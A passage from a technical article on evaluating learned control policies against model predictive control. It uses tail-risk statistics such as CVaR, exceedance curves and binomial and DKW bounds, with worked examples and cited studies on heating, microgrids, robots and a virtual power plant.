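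Which controller has the lower mean total depends on the penalty weight. If the weight is multiplied by k, the mean totals are 100 + k for the MPC and 95 + 4.5k for the learned policy. These are equal when k = 5/3.5 ≈ 1.43, so the MPC has the lower mean if the true weight is more than 43% above the assumed one. Many penalty weights are not known that precisely. The tail comparison is much less sensitive to the weight. The CVaRs are 100 + 10k for the MPC and 95 + 90k for the learned policy, so the learned policy has the lower CVaR only if the true weight is below a sixteenth of the assumed one.

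### Choosing a statistic

Each of these statistics is correct, and they disagree because they measure different things.

| Question | Statistic | MPC | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will many episodes cost on average? | Mean total cost | €101 | €99.50 |
| How often is there a violation? | Violation rate | 10% | 3% |
| How large is the penalty when there is one? | Mean penalty given a violation | €10 | €150 |
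| What penalty do at most 5% of episodes exceed? | VaR 0.05 of the penalty | €10 | €0 |
| What do the worst 5% of episodes cost on average? | CVaR 0.05 of the total | €110 | €185 |
| What was the worst result in the test? | Maximum total cost | €110 | €245 |
| What changes if one controller replaces the other? | Paired difference in total cost | – | €5 or more cheaper in 97 episodes, at least €135 dearer in 3 |

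The violation rate and the mean penalty when a violation occurs should be reported together, since their product is the overall mean penalty. This is 0.10 × €10 = €1 for the MPC and 0.03 × €150 = €4.50 for the learned policy.

VaR suits a requirement that specifies a percentile, such as a contract that tolerates a breach on one day in twenty. But it does not reflect the severity of breaches beyond that percentile, so the learned policy's VaR 0.05 would still be zero with three penalties of €15,000. The maximum reflects severity but tends to grow with the number of episodes, so it is comparable only between controllers that ran the same number.

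The paired difference is the learned policy's total minus the MPC's total in the same scenario. Its mean is −€1.50 whichever scenarios contain the violations, but the individual differences depend on whether the MPC also had a penalty in the three bad scenarios. If it did, the learned policy cost €135 more in each, and these scenarios are probably difficult. If it had none, the learned policy cost €145 more in each, and the MPC's result shows that the violations were avoidable. Sorting loses this information because it puts the scenarios in a different order in each controller's stack, so the evaluator should also plot the paired differences.

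The learned policy has a lower cost in 97 of the 100 scenarios, but that count alone doesn't show which controller is better overall because it ignores the size of the differences.

Calculating paired differences requires results for each scenario, which many public benchmarks don't provide. On the hidden buildings of the heating and ventilation competition, Chen and colleagues scored 0.01185 with the hard-constrained MPC and 0.01184 with the best soft-constrained one. These averages don't show whether the controllers performed equally in every building or each did clearly better in some of them.

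### When the curves cross

If one controller's exceedance curve is never above the other's, that controller is at least as good on penalties by every measure in the table except the size given a violation and the paired difference. It also has the lower mean for any charge that rises with the penalty. That leaves only the operating costs to compare.

In the worked example, the curves cross at a penalty of €10. The MPC's curve starts at 10% and drops to zero there, while the learned policy's starts at 3% and continues to €150, so the learned policy has the lower curve only below €10.

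An evaluator with a budget can look it up on the horizontal axis. At €5 per episode, the MPC exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes and the learned policy in 3%. At €20, the MPC never exceeds it, but the learned policy still does in 3% of episodes. The ranking therefore depends on which side of the crossing the budget is on.

The area under an exceedance curve is the mean penalty, so without a budget, the areas between the curves show what the evaluator is trading. To the left of the crossing, the learned policy saves (0.10 − 0.03) × 10 = €0.70 per episode. To the right, it loses 0.03 × (150 − 10) = €4.20. The net loss of €3.50, set against a €5 saving in operating cost, leaves the €1.50 advantage in the mean. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether savings of €5 per episode can make up for the harm done by a €150 violation.

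Choosing a single α for CVaR after seeing the results invites cherry-picking, so it is better to fix α beforehand and then plot CVaR for every α as a check. For a tail fraction of at least 10%, CVaR is 100 + 1/α for the MPC and 95 + 4.5/α for the learned policy. The two are equal at α = 0.7, so the learned policy looks as good as the MPC only when the average covers at least the worst 70% of episodes. The tail result therefore does not depend on the choice of 5%.

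The CVaR plot can also show which controller is better when the exceedance curves of total cost cross. If one controller has the lower CVaR at every α, including α = 1, which is the mean, it has the lower expected loss under any loss function that rises with total cost at a constant or increasing rate. Anyone neutral or averse to risk should then prefer it. Neither controller meets this condition in the example, because the learned policy has the lower mean.

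The episodes beyond the crossing are also worth examining individually. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cumulative violation cost over time in 40 episodes for each of several policies and highlighted the four worst. In the navigation tasks, the cost in those episodes built up over large parts of the run. This suggests a robot that keeps violating constraints, which calls for a different fix than one brief collision does. The crossing in the worked example rests on only three episodes, so its confidence interval is wide.

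### Why the tail average splits exactly

The €185 in the worked example divided neatly into €95 and €90. This always works, provided that both parts are averages over the same episodes. Let k = αn be the number of episodes in the tail, assumed to be whole, and let S be the k episodes with the highest total cost. Then

CVaR α(J) = (1/k) Σ (Cᵢ + wVᵢ) = (1/k) Σ Cᵢ + (1/k) Σ wVᵢ, with every sum over i in S

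The split is exact because the second step only rearranges a finite sum. It also works with several constraints, each shown as its own coloured band in the bar.

If two episodes tie for the last place in the tail, such as €110 + €0 and €100 + €10, choosing one over the other changes the split but not the CVaR. Averaging the tied episodes gives a split that does not depend on their order in the file.

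Computing the tail of each part separately gives something else. A formula in Lei, Hans and Sopasakis (2021), in *Optimal operation of microgrids with risk-constrained state of charge*, makes the reason clear. For n equally likely episodes, CVaR α is the largest weighted average one can get with weights that add up to one and are each at most 1/(αn). With 100 episodes and α = 0.05, no weight may exceed 1/5, so the best choice is to put 1/5 on each of the five worst. Let μᵢ be the weights that maximise the average of J. Then

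CVaR α(J) = Σ μᵢCᵢ + Σ μᵢwVᵢ ≤ CVaR α(C) + CVaR α(wV)

The inequality holds because these weights are permitted for both C and wV, but other weights may give either one a higher average. Adding the separate tail averages can therefore overstate the tail average of the total, but never understate it.

For example, nine episodes might each have an operating cost of €100 and no penalty, while a tenth has an operating cost of €60 and a penalty of €80. The separate maxima, €100 and €80, add up to €180, but no episode cost that much. The worst total is €140, from the tenth episode. A low operating cost with a high penalty is a natural combination in control, since a controller that saves money by heating less is more likely to let the room get cold.

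Adding the separate quantiles of operating cost and penalty can overstate or understate the quantile of their total. Suppose that, of 100 episodes, four have an operating cost of €150 and no penalty, four have an operating cost of €100 and a penalty of €50, and the other 92 have an operating cost of €100 and no penalty. VaR 0.05 is €100 for the operating cost and zero for the penalty, but it is €150 for the total, because eight episodes have a total of €150.

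Separate plots of the parts have the same limitation. *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares several controllers for road traffic, including some that combine a learned policy with MPC. One figure shows the total time vehicles spend in the network, others show the total and maximum violation of the queue-length limits, and another shows a combined cost that includes a quadratic penalty for long queues. These figures are more informative than most comparisons, but a reader cannot match points across them to find out whether the worst combined costs came from slow traffic or from long queues. A stacked bar for each run would show this.

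### A power plant's cost, part by part

*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost breakdown for a simulated virtual power plant, a group of small resources that one operator runs together. The resources were solar panels, a battery, electric-vehicle chargers and the cooling of a business park. An MPC controller with fixed weights planned the next hour and replanned every five minutes. The alternative was a fine-tuned language model that chose a mode for each resource every half hour. The modes changed settings in the same kind of optimisation, such as the penalty weight on unfinished vehicle charging, so the alternative is a hybrid of a learned policy and an optimisation-based controller.

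Both ran the same 300 scenarios of 12 hours with the same disturbances. The means, in yuan per scenario, were:

| Part of the cost | MPC | Language-model coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the tariff | 15,019 | 14,897 | −122 |
| Import above the contracted limit | 17,716 | 17,050 | −665 |
| Vehicle charging not delivered | 1,415 | 719 | −696 |
| Temperature outside the comfort band | 21 | 13 | −9 |
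| Total | 34,172 | 32,679 | −1,492 |

He and colleagues call the total the operating cost, but penalties make up 56% of it for the MPC, 54% for the coordinator, and 92% of the difference between the two. The coordinator saved less than 1% on electricity, but someone who saw only the headline saving of 4.4% would probably assume that it came from buying electricity more cheaply.

The charge for exceeding the import limit is so large because the rate is 8 yuan per kWh, while electricity itself costs about 0.65 to 1.25 yuan. Dividing each controller's charge by 8 gives roughly 2,210 kWh above the limit for the MPC and 2,130 kWh for the coordinator, a reduction of only 4%. Much of this excess may be unavoidable. The park's basic load reaches 1,800 kW and the nominal limit is 1,500 kW, so some excess is certain after sunset. The breakdown does not separate the unavoidable part, which an optimiser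 with perfect foresight could estimate.

All four parts are lower for the coordinator, so its mean total stays lower however an evaluator scales the three penalty prices. This ranking is therefore much more reliable than the one in the worked example.

The vehicle charging row shows why penalties should be computed scenario by scenario. The price of an undelivered kilowatt-hour ranges from 10 to 30 yuan, depending on how urgent the charging is in that scenario. The MPC left an average of 86.3 kWh undelivered, at an average price of 16.4 yuan. The coordinator left an average of 48.6 kWh, mostly in less urgent scenarios, so its average price was 14.8 yuan. Multiplying the coordinator's average shortfall by the MPC's average price would give a penalty of 797 yuan instead of 719, an error of 11%.

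The study also included an ordinary learned policy, trained with PPO, that set the power of each resource directly. Its mean total cost was 37,816 yuan, 10.7% more than the MPC's. The published breakdown does not cover this policy, but it left an average of 393 kWh of vehicle charging undelivered. At the lowest price of 10 yuan per kWh, the penalty is at least 3,926 yuan, which is 2,511 yuan more than the MPC's penalty. That difference equals 69% of the gap in total cost.

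The coordinator's saving over the MPC varied with the main difficulty in each scenario, which the overall means don't show. The saving was between 5% and 6% when the difficulty was a lack of sunshine, urgent vehicle charging or a tight import limit. In very hot weather it was 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, because the cooling had to run almost constantly and the coordinator had little left to decide.

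The breakdown consists of means, so it describes an average scenario and not the worst 5%. He and colleagues mention that the differences in cost have a long upper tail, caused by scenarios in which a competing controller can no longer keep a constraint satisfied. Drawing the stacked distribution would require the same four numbers for each of the 300 scenarios.

### Two MPC controllers with different violations

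Optimisation-based controllers can also differ from each other in the tail. In the microgrid study, Lei and colleagues simulated a small isolated grid with solar panels, a conventional generator, an energy store and a load. The store held up to 4 units of energy, and the controller was supposed to keep the level between 1 and 3 to slow the store's ageing. Load and sunshine were uncertain, so both versions of the controller planned with a tree of possible forecasts.

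The chance-constrained version limited the probability of leaving the range to α at each step of the plan. The risk-constrained version limited the CVaR of the distance outside the range, so the size of an excursion mattered too. Each ran for one simulated week of 336 half-hour steps.

| Controller | α | Average operating cost | Steps outside the range | Share of steps inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
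| Chance-constrained | 0.1 | 3.35 | 9 | 97.3% |
| Chance-constrained | 0.2 | 3.35 | 12 | 96.4% |
| Chance-constrained | 0.5 | 3.30 | 43 | 87.2% |
| Risk-constrained | 0.1 | 3.36 | 7 | 97.9% |
| Risk-constrained | 0.2 | 3.36 | 8 | 97.6% |
| Risk-constrained | 0.5 | 3.33 | 18 | 94.6% |

Operating cost here covers fuel, switching the generator on and off, and unused solar power, but not violations. The chance-constrained controller with α = 0.5 has the lowest operating cost of the six. It is about 1% cheaper than the risk-constrained controller with the same α, but spends 25 more steps outside the range. Their total costs would be equal if each such step carried a penalty of roughly 0.4, or an eighth of the average cost of a step.

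The chance-constrained controller also had the largest excursions of all the runs. With α = 0.5, the risk-constrained controller never went more than 0.05 units outside the range. This agrees with the theory. According to one sentence in the paper, the risk-constrained controller had more violations, but this contradicts both the results table and the discussion of the plot.

The definition also seems inconsistent with the results. Lei and colleagues define the distance outside the range as non-negative and require its CVaR to be at most zero. Taken literally, this forbids every predicted excursion whatever the value of α, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. But the results change with α, so the simulations probably used a signed distance, in which room to spare under some forecasts offsets excursions under others.

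The study covers only one week, which amounts to a single episode, so it cannot show how violations vary between episodes. It also doesn't include a learned policy. It does show that different MPC formulations can have different violation tails, so an evaluator might reach a different verdict on a learned policy by comparing it with a risk-constrained MPC instead of a chance-constrained one.

### Common plotting faults

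Lei and colleagues plotted the sizes of the violations, leaving out every step without one, and rightly said so in the caption. But a plot of seven violations can look as substantial as a plot of 43. Printing the share of zeros next to each distribution, as in the last column of the table, prevents this misreading.

Removing outliers is far more harmful. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a documentation page for a safe reinforcement learning library, plots the distribution of episode costs during training for several algorithms. Both captions say that the plots filter out data points over three standard deviations. The page also uses maximum violation as one criterion for judging the algorithms, but the filter is most likely to remove the largest violations.

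In the worked example, the learned policy's penalty has a mean of €4.50 and a standard deviation of 150 × √(0.03 × 0.97) ≈ €25.60. The cutoff is 4.5 + 3 × 25.6 ≈ €81, so the filter removes all three violations and the policy appears safe. The MPC's penalty has a mean of €1 and a standard deviation of €3, so its cutoff is exactly €10 and all ten of its violations stay in the plot.

The size of the penalty makes no difference. If a penalty of L occurs with probability p and there is no penalty otherwise, the filter removes it when

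L > pL + 3L√(p(1 − p))

Dividing by L and rearranging gives (1 − p)/p > 9, or p < 0.1. The filter thus deletes any such penalty that occurs in fewer than 10% of episodes, regardless of its size.

Failed runs can disappear in a similar way. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach et al., 2026) trains a network to set the weights of a fast, short-horizon MPC for a small racing car, so that this MPC imitates a slow, long-horizon one. The paper reports a mean computing time of 545 milliseconds for the long-horizon MPC when it relied on camera images, but a footnote discloses that this mean excludes two of the 200 samples, in which the solver failed to converge. Those two failures matter more to an operator than the mean does, and they belong in the main results as failures.

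The same study shows the problem with standard-deviation bars. The new controller's imitation error was 0.0126 ± 0.0335. This error cannot be negative, but a bar of one standard deviation would extend down to −0.021. Trisovic and colleagues recognised that the errors had a heavy tail and added better statistics in an appendix, including a median of 0.0032, about a quarter of the mean, and a 90th percentile of 0.029. These statistics also allow a clearer comparison with the long-horizon MPC that used the same camera images, which had half the median error but almost the same 90th percentile.

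For the learned policy in the worked example, an error bar of one standard deviation around the mean penalty would run from about −€21 to €30. The only penalty that occurred in that interval is zero, and the €150 violations lie far outside it.

Violin plots and density curves usually smooth the data by replacing each point with a small bell curve. When 97 of 100 penalties are zero, half the area of those 97 curves falls below zero, where no penalty can be, and the other half looks like a range of small violations. A logarithmic axis omits the zeros because it cannot represent them. It is also unsuitable for the stacked bars, because readers can no longer add the lengths of the two parts by eye.

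Finally, plotting software often scales each panel to fit its own data. The MPC's penalties of €10 and the learned policy's penalties of €150 would then look equally tall. A shared axis that doesn't start at zero distorts the operating costs instead. If the axis starts at €90, the MPC's €100 looks twice as high as the learned policy's €95.

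## How many test episodes a tail estimate needs

In the worked example, the case against the learned policy rests on three violations in 100 episodes. Another 100 episodes could easily contain one violation or five, and a rarer kind of violation might not appear at all.

### What a clean test rules out

Let p be the true violation rate. The chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the 37% chance, mentioned earlier, that 100 episodes miss a violation with a 1% rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an evaluator needs so many clean episodes that a controller with rate p would produce them at most 5% of the time:

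(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 clean episodes. For p = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Solving for p instead gives an upper limit on the rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n clean episodes, or about 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
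| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The top two rows are typical of tests on robot hardware. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40.

Trisovic and colleagues tested their racing-car controller in simulation on 100 random arrangements of obstacles. The car avoided every obstacle in 99 of them and stopped completely in the other. With no crashes in 100 runs, the crash rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit holds only if the arrangements are independent draws from those the car will meet in use. If the stop counts as a failure, the limit rises to 4.7%. The result also depends on how hard the arrangements are. On 100 arrangements with twice as many obstacles, the car completed the lap in only 94.

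Test episodes from the same winter can be correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent episodes. Suppose 100 clean winter fortnights come from ten winters, ten from each, and results from the same winter have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction for clustered data gives an effective sample size of 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36, which raises the upper limit from 3% to about 8%. Time steps within an episode are even more closely related, so the whole episode should count as one observation.

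Evaluators also have to fix the number of episodes in advance. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against running a policy until enough favourable results appear. An evaluator who restarted the count after every violation would eventually get 299 clean episodes in a row from almost any controller.

### When the test does find violations

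The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of violation rates reasonably consistent with k violations in n episodes. For three violations in 100 episodes, the 95% interval runs from 0.6%, the rate at which three or more violations would have a 2.5% chance, to 8.5%, the rate at which three or fewer would have that chance. The upper end is about 14 times the lower. For the MPC controller's ten violations, the interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%.

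An upper limit on how often runs exceed a threshold does not limit how far they exceed it. In *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to imitate the optimal controllers of 28 simulated linear systems. For each system, they recorded how far the network's cost exceeded the optimum in 200 runs and took the largest excess as a threshold. They then counted how many of 1,000 fresh runs exceeded that threshold. For systems where no run did, the upper limit on the exceedance rate was 0.3%, and for all 28 systems it was at most 3.1%. Requiring all 28 limits to hold at once raised the highest to just under 3.8%.

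One of the systems was an inverted pendulum, for which the network had been fine-tuned. Half of the runs had an excess cost of no more than 4.4%. The threshold was an excess of 11 times the optimal cost, and only six runs in 1,000 went over it, which put the upper limit on the probability of exceeding it at 1.2%. This low limit doesn't rule out large excess costs, because runs could fall well short of optimal without crossing the threshold, and the worst run's excess was 62 times the optimal cost.

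A single episode can change CVaR a lot. In the worked example, one more violation would raise the learned policy's CVaR 0.05 from €185 to €215, and one fewer would lower it to €155, because each €150 penalty is averaged over only five episodes. The standard error of this estimate is roughly €512/√n, or about €51 for 100 episodes. Reducing it to €10 would take about 2,600 episodes.

Still, the ranking in this example is more certain than the size of the gap. If every violation costs €150 and the true rate is between 0.6% and 8.5%, the learned policy's true CVaR 0.05 is between €114 and €245, above the MPC's €110. This conclusion depends on the assumption that every violation costs the same €150, for which three identical observations are weak evidence.

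### Bounds on the whole distribution

An evaluator who plots an exceedance curve needs a margin of error for the whole curve. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one without any assumption about the curve's shape. Let F(x) be the true share of episodes with a cost of at most x, and Fₙ(x) the share in a test of n independent episodes. Then

P(the largest gap between Fₙ and F exceeds ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

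Setting the right side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 100 episodes, ε is 0.136, so the 95% band extends 13.6 percentage points above and below the measured curve. If 3% of test episodes have a penalty above €100, the true share could be as high as 16.6%. The band also allows up to 13.6% of episodes to have a higher penalty than any in the test, so it puts no upper limit on the penalties in the worst tenth. Narrowing the band to one percentage point on each side takes about 18,400 episodes.

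The band is wide because it has to hold at every cost level at once. A bound on one quantile can be much tighter. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, use a classical bound that simply picks one of the sorted results. With 100 episodes, the second-largest cost is a 95% upper bound on VaR 0.05. It can be too low only if at most one episode reached the true VaR, and the chance of that is at most

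0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%

In the worked example, the learned policy's penalty has an estimated VaR 0.05 of zero, but the upper bound is €150. For the MPC, the estimate and the bound are both €10. Any such bound requires at least 59 episodes for VaR 0.05 and 299 for VaR 0.01. The calculation for a 1% violation rate is the same as for VaR 0.01, so it also gives 299.

Vincent and colleagues also tightened the one-sided DKW band in 2024, using an exact formula from 1951. The gain is small: with 40 episodes, the margin shrinks from 0.194 to 0.189. They tested the band on five robot policies trained by imitation, after changing the colours of objects or backgrounds in the simulation. For each task, they built 100 bands from 40 episodes each and compared them with a distribution from 1,000 episodes. The bands held in 91% to 97% of cases, close to the intended 95%. The raw distributions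 from the same 40 episodes were too optimistic about half the time, as expected of an unbiased estimate.

Bounding many constraints separately takes more episodes. The usual method is to apply DKW to each combination of constraint and time step and divide the permitted error among them. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) does this, then takes the largest of the resulting quantile bounds. Two temperature bounds at 96 time steps give 192 combinations, which need about 2.8 times as many episodes as a single one-sided band for the same margin. An evaluator who needs only the worst violation in each episode can avoid the extra episodes by recording that maximum and bounding its distribution directly.

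### Why a CVaR bound needs a known maximum

CVaR is harder to bound than VaR because it depends on how bad the worst episodes are. Suppose one episode in 1,000 carries a penalty of €1 million. A test of 100 episodes misses this penalty 90% of the time, yet the penalty adds 0.001 × €1,000,000 / 0.05 = €20,000 to CVaR 0.05. Any upper bound on CVaR or the mean calculated from the test alone could be too low, because the test could have missed a rare and large enough penalty. VaR doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of costs further out in the tail.

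The usual remedy is to assume a maximum possible cost, M. The 2023 study uses a bound equivalent to one that Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived and found tighter than an earlier bound in most of their tests. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the one-sided DKW margin, ε = √(ln 20 / 2n) for 95% confidence.
2. Assume that a share ε of all episodes costs the maximum, M.
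3. Fill the rest of the worst fraction α with the most expensive test episodes, and average.

If ε is larger than α, the assumed episodes fill the whole tail and the bound is M. This happens below 600 episodes for CVaR 0.05 and below 150 for CVaR 0.1. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes per policy, so this method can give no bound on CVaR 0.1 tighter than M.

The next table applies the bound to the learned policy from the worked example, assuming that larger tests again found a €150 penalty in 3% of episodes. The estimate is €185 in every row.

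| Episodes | Upper bound if M = €400 | Upper bound if M = €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €400 | €1,000 |
| 1,000 | €365 | €829 |
| 10,000 | €260 | €407 |
| 100,000 | €209 | €255 |

The choice of M matters as much as a tenfold increase in episodes, so it needs a physical justification. For example, a house cannot stay below the outdoor temperature for long, which limits the kelvin-hours in a fortnight. Where no natural limit exists, Vincent and colleagues suggest clipping the cost at each step. The bound then applies only to the clipped cost, and clipping may remove the violations the evaluator is worried about.

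Another option is to assume that large costs become rare quickly enough. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers costs whose tails are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning they shrink at least as fast as those of a normal or an exponential distribution. But a test with few tail episodes can't verify this assumption.

The theorems restated in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) show that a lower bound on CVaR requires only a known minimum. Penalties are never negative, so zero can always serve as that minimum. Without any assumption about the maximum, a large enough test can therefore prove that a tail is unacceptable, but not that it is acceptable.

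In 2023 experiments with simulated walking and swimming robots, Vincent and colleagues computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 new episodes each time. The bounds on VaR and failure probability were quite tight, while those on CVaR and the mean were somewhat loose. The settings were mild, with 80% confidence and a tail covering the worst 30% of episodes, but ε was still 0.09, so the CVaR bound assigned the maximum cost to nearly a third of the tail.

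Simulator errors add to all these margins. If the real share of episodes above any given cost can exceed the simulated share by up to s, the limit on the violation rate rises by s, and the CVaR bound uses ε + s instead of ε. If s is five percentage points, no number of simulated episodes can bring the bound on CVaR 0.05 below M.

Choosing among several policies by their test results also weakens the bounds. If five policies each have a 95% bound and the evaluator picks the lowest, that bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 0.95⁵ = 77%. Restoring 95% requires a confidence of about 99% for each bound, which raises the number of clean episodes needed to certify a 1% violation rate from 299 to 457. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose a policy first and then certify it on new episodes. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does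 this with an independent validation batch for the final policy.

### Certifying a learned approximation of MPC

One direct comparison with an optimisation-based controller includes a statistical guarantee. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to propose a complete sequence of control inputs, as MPC does, but much faster. A filter uses a model of the system to predict the path each proposal would produce. It applies the proposal if that path meets every constraint and its objective value is at most slightly worse than that of a stored backup plan. Otherwise, it applies the backup.

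They tested each policy on 3,000 random starts in each of four simulated tasks and ran ordinary MPC from the same starts. Every episode received two scores between 0 and 1. One was the share of steps at which the filter applied the network's proposal. The other was the difference in cost from MPC, divided by the larger of the two costs, with a score of 1 if either controller failed. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the true means of both scores:

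margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) = √(ln 40 / 6,000) = 0.0248

For each fixed robot-arm policy, the bounds guarantee with 95% confidence that the filter applies at least 94.3% of proposals on average and that the mean cost difference is at most 2.8%. These bounds require a known maximum score, which is available because scores lie between 0 and 1.

However, the guarantee covers only the mean. A mean difference of 0.028 still allows the worst 5% of episodes to average a difference of 0.028 / 0.05 = 0.56, which could mean costs more than twice as high as MPC's. The filtered policies had no violations in 3,000 episodes, so the binomial limit puts each policy's violation rate below 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2%.

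Even the 0.1% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation used the same model as the filter. When the two models match, a theorem rules out violations under stated assumptions. Those assumptions hold by construction or through a certified bound for two of the tasks, but are supported only by numerical checks for the other two. Without the filter, violations occurred in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes.

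The large test also showed that MPC failed in 0.5% of episodes on a task with a chain of masses. A test of 100 episodes would have a 61% chance of missing failures this rare. Small errors in the measured joint positions and speeds of the robot arm had a far larger effect, lowering MPC's success rate by 49 percentage points, whereas the unfiltered learned policies kept their 91.3% success rate at errors ten times as large. The guarantee for exact measurements therefore doesn't carry over to a robot with noisy measurements.

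### Variation between episodes and between training seeds

All these bounds apply to one fixed policy. Someone who wants to know how well a training method works faces a second source of variation, the training seed. With S policies and n separate episodes for each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²(seeds) / S + σ²(episodes) / (Sn)

Running more episodes per policy reduces the error from chance differences between episodes, but not the variation between trained policies, which can be much larger. In the robot-arm results of Clement and colleagues, a standard network without the filter succeeded in 76.0% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points between trained policies. With 300 episodes per policy, chance differences between episodes alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.5 points, so running 3,000 would have made the average barely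 more precise.

The spread between seeds is hard to estimate from only a few. Tetteh and Fleming mostly used three, and calculated the standard deviation by dividing by the number of seeds instead of one less, which makes it about 18% smaller with three seeds. After correcting for the divisor, a conventional 95% interval for OQ-SAC's average CVaR 0.1 on PointPush1, estimated at 204, runs from zero to about 630. The interval assumes roughly normal variation, which three values can't confirm.

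A two-level bootstrap combines both sources of variation by resampling the test results:

1. Draw S policies at random from the S trained ones, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw n scenarios with replacement, and use the same ones for every policy and for the MPC, to keep the pairs together.
3. Recalculate the statistic, such as the difference in CVaR.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

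For a decision about one particular policy, the evaluator skips the first step.

The bootstrap works reasonably well for means but poorly in the tail, because it resamples only the costs observed in the test. For the learned policy in the worked example, it gives a 95% interval for CVaR 0.05 of €95 to €245. The lower end is the cost with no violations, even though violations occurred in the test. The upper end is the largest observed cost, and the interval cannot extend beyond it even if unobserved episodes could cost much more. If a policy had no violations in 100 test episodes, the bootstrap interval for its violation rate would run from zero to zero, whereas the binomial upper limit would be 3%. Resampling policies from three seeds also gives only ten different combinations.

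### Getting more out of a limited test

Paired tests can be used when both controllers ran the same scenarios. To compare violation rates, the evaluator counts only the scenarios in which exactly one controller had a violation. If the rates are equal, either controller is equally likely to be the one with the violation. Suppose the learned policy's three violations in the worked example all occurred in scenarios where the MPC also had one. That leaves seven scenarios in which only the MPC had a violation, and the chance of a split at least this uneven is 2 × 0.5⁷ = 1.6%. If the violations never coincided, the split would be ten for the MPC and three for the learned policy, and the chance would be 9.2%. The separate binomial intervals overlap in both cases and can't distinguish the two cases. The test assumes that the scenarios are independent, but the two results within a scenario need not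 be.

Pairing helps much less with mean total cost in this example. The learned policy saves €1.50 on average, with a standard error of about €2.60 without pairing and €2.40 to €2.60 with it, depending on which violations coincide. Most of the variation comes from the three large penalties, and the MPC has no penalties of similar size to offset them. It would take roughly 1,000 episodes to distinguish the saving from zero.

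Importance sampling adds extra difficult scenarios to a test and weights them to match their real frequency. Suppose cold spells make up 2% of winter fortnights and a controller violates the constraint in a fifth of them but never otherwise, so the overall violation rate is 0.4%. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would contain about four violations and have a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If half of the episodes are cold spells, the test yields about 100 violations, each with a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and the standard error falls to 0.036 points. Ordinary sampling would need about 31,000 episodes to reach the same standard error.

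This approach also requires the evaluator to know both the true frequencies and where violations occur. If cold spells are twice as common as assumed, the true rate is twice the estimate. A single violation in a mild fortnight would have a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 and add 0.2 points, half as much as all the other violations combined. Such unexpected violations are a particular risk when comparing two kinds of controller, because scenarios chosen to be hard for MPC may not be the ones in which a learned policy fails. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling to assess self-driving policies, but that the real distribution of environments is difficult to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

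Their own method corrects a simulator with a small number of real trials. They run the robot in some environments both in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference, and add it to the average of many further simulations. This saved 20% to 25% of the hardware trials in their experiments, though they describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The method requires scores with known limits and real trials in randomly chosen environments. It estimates only the mean, so it doesn't replace the episodes needed to estimate the tail.

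An extreme-value fit extrapolates beyond the worst cost in the test. The evaluator chooses a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which episodes exceed it:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets how heavy it is, with ξ = 0 giving an exponential tail. Suppose ten of 100 episodes exceed the threshold u and σ is €20. The cost exceeded in one episode in 1,000 is then u + €92 if ξ is 0, but u + €360 if ξ is 0.5. With ten excesses, the standard error of ξ is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the data can't distinguish these two cases.

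The fit also assumes that the largest violations come from the same process as the moderate ones. This may be reasonable for a house that gets gradually colder in worse weather. It is much less reasonable if the extreme cases arise when an MPC solver finds no plan or a learned policy enters a state outside its training data, because ordinary violations can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen or how large the penalties are.

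## Deciding whether a learned policy can be deployed

Even a large test leaves the tail of the penalty distribution uncertain, so an operator needs a rule for acting on an uncertain estimate. The operator should set that rule before testing, because someone who already knows that a policy saves 15% on electricity will find it easier to excuse its violations.

### An acceptance procedure

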